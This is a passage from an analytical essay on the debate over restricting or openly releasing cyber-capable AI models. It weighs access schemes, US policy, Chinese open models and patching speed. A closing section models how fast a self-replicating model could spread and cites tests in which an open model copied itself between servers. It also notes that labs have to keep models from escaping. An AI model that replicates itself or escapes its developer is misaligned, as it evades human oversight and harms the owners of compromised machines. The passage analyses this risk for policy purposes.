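Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. The Next Web reported that he later predicted open models would "be kings" in AI security. After the break-in, Nvidia started an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, but Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the incident supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's.

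Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs, which is easier than breaking into a hardened network. GLM-5.2 did this well even though it was months behind the best models at hacking. Defenders may therefore lose little if the newest hacking ability stays restricted for half a year, but a lot if governments also try to remove older open models. Delangue also said that attackers don't respect guardrails. In this case the attackers were agents running mostly on OpenAI's own unreleased model, so the attack happened despite closed weights and was not caused by open ones.

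Another remedy for the refusals is to check who defenders are and give them a hosted model that refuses less. Anthropic widened such a scheme on 6 October, opening three levels of access to security professionals who qualify, including access to Claude Mythos 5.1. This should help companies that apply in advance, but it helps less if a company discovers an intruder before it has applied, or can't send its logs to an outside company. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its position is more moderate than the arguments Delangue and Sacks each drew from the incident.

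### Who decides who gets access

Restricted access also gives a few people a lot of power. In April, Anthropic chose which organisations would learn about flaws in everyone's software. In June, the Commerce Department took over part of that decision. Its letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees (Tech Policy Press). A hospital or small software company not on the list had to rely on others to find and fix flaws in the programs it used.

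The rules are hard to challenge because the public can't read them. In a June executive order, President Trump asked for a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Just Security explains. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

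This is a serious objection to how the United States has restricted models, but a law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could address much of it. Publishing the weights would also permanently end the government's control over everyone's access, including that of people nearly all sides would like to exclude.

### Does restriction only delay?

Critics also argue that restrictions help rivals. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed customers that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. An article in Lawfare notes that earlier chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap. It reports that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61%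 of usage among the top models in 2026.

The figures show that customers want Chinese models, but not that restrictions caused the demand. The models are much cheaper, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order, so it must have trained the model beforehand. An 18-day outage is more likely to have changed what some customers bought than how fast anyone's research advanced.

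A better version of the objection is that American restrictions miss the models that are hardest to recall. The August framework does not cover open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework could never have dealt with Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Oddly, officials can hold back a hosted model that its developer could switch off at any time, while a foreign company can publish a somewhat weaker one that can't be recalled. Restricting only American companies can still gain a few months, but lasting control would need China's cooperation.

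In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. The patching table supports their emphasis on resilience. If owners take 18 months to install half the patches, extending the delay from three months to six cuts the vulnerable share from 89% to 79%. If owners took one month, a three-month delay would cut it to 13%. Faster patching also helps against attackers whom no restriction could have stopped.

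However, resilience and delay are less opposed than the debate suggests, because a delay achieves little unless society uses it to patch quickly.

### If the model could copy itself

When people use a model to attack others, the harm grows roughly with the number of attackers, so it may be reasonable to accept some crime in return for a tool that millions of people can use to protect themselves. A model that could spread on its own would change that calculation, because one person could start an outbreak that would continue without anyone directing it.

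As with the researchers who received LLaMA, the number of people with the weights matters as much as how careful each one is. If each of 10,000 holders had only a one in 10,000 chance of setting such a model loose, by malice or mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so, even if the average holder meant well.

Patching would also lower R, the reproduction number. If a copy's chance of finding a new victim is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, halving that number halves R. The table shows how long patching alone would take to bring R down to 1 from two starting values. The higher value, 90, is roughly the R for a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that survives for ten days and never runs out of weak targets.

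| Time for half to install the patch | From R = 3 | From R = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 3.2 years |
| 18 months | 2.4 years | 9.7 years |

A six-month delay could therefore prevent an outbreak where owners patch quickly and R starts low. In most other cases, it would only make the outbreak smaller or slower. Defenders could shorten these times by also removing copies sooner, since halving a copy's survival time halves R again. But a model that kept finding new flaws would offset part of the benefit of patching.

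Delangue's argument is weaker in this situation. An open-weight model helps a company defend itself if it has a security team and spare GPUs, but R is an average over everyone's machines. A replicator could keep growing on neglected servers even if well-run companies removed it within hours. Defenders would still need good tools, probably more than they do now, but these would have to reach internet providers and cloud companies that could act for owners who do nothing.

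People can use a model without having its weights, but much of the dispute treats the two as the same thing. Glasswing's partners use Mythos through hosted services, so Anthropic could add a thousand more defenders without giving any of them weights to leak. For a model that could replicate between well-defended machines, the most sensible policy would be to widen hosted access quickly, especially for defenders, and to withhold the weights even if others would catch up in six months. The case for withholding weights is much less convincing for weaker models, and for some it is too late, since anyone can already download Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself between poorly defended servers in Palisade's tests.

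Withholding a model from the public does nothing to stop it from escaping its developer. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work in July. A lab that keeps its most dangerous model private still has to contain it, and fewer outsiders can examine the model and warn the lab of problems.
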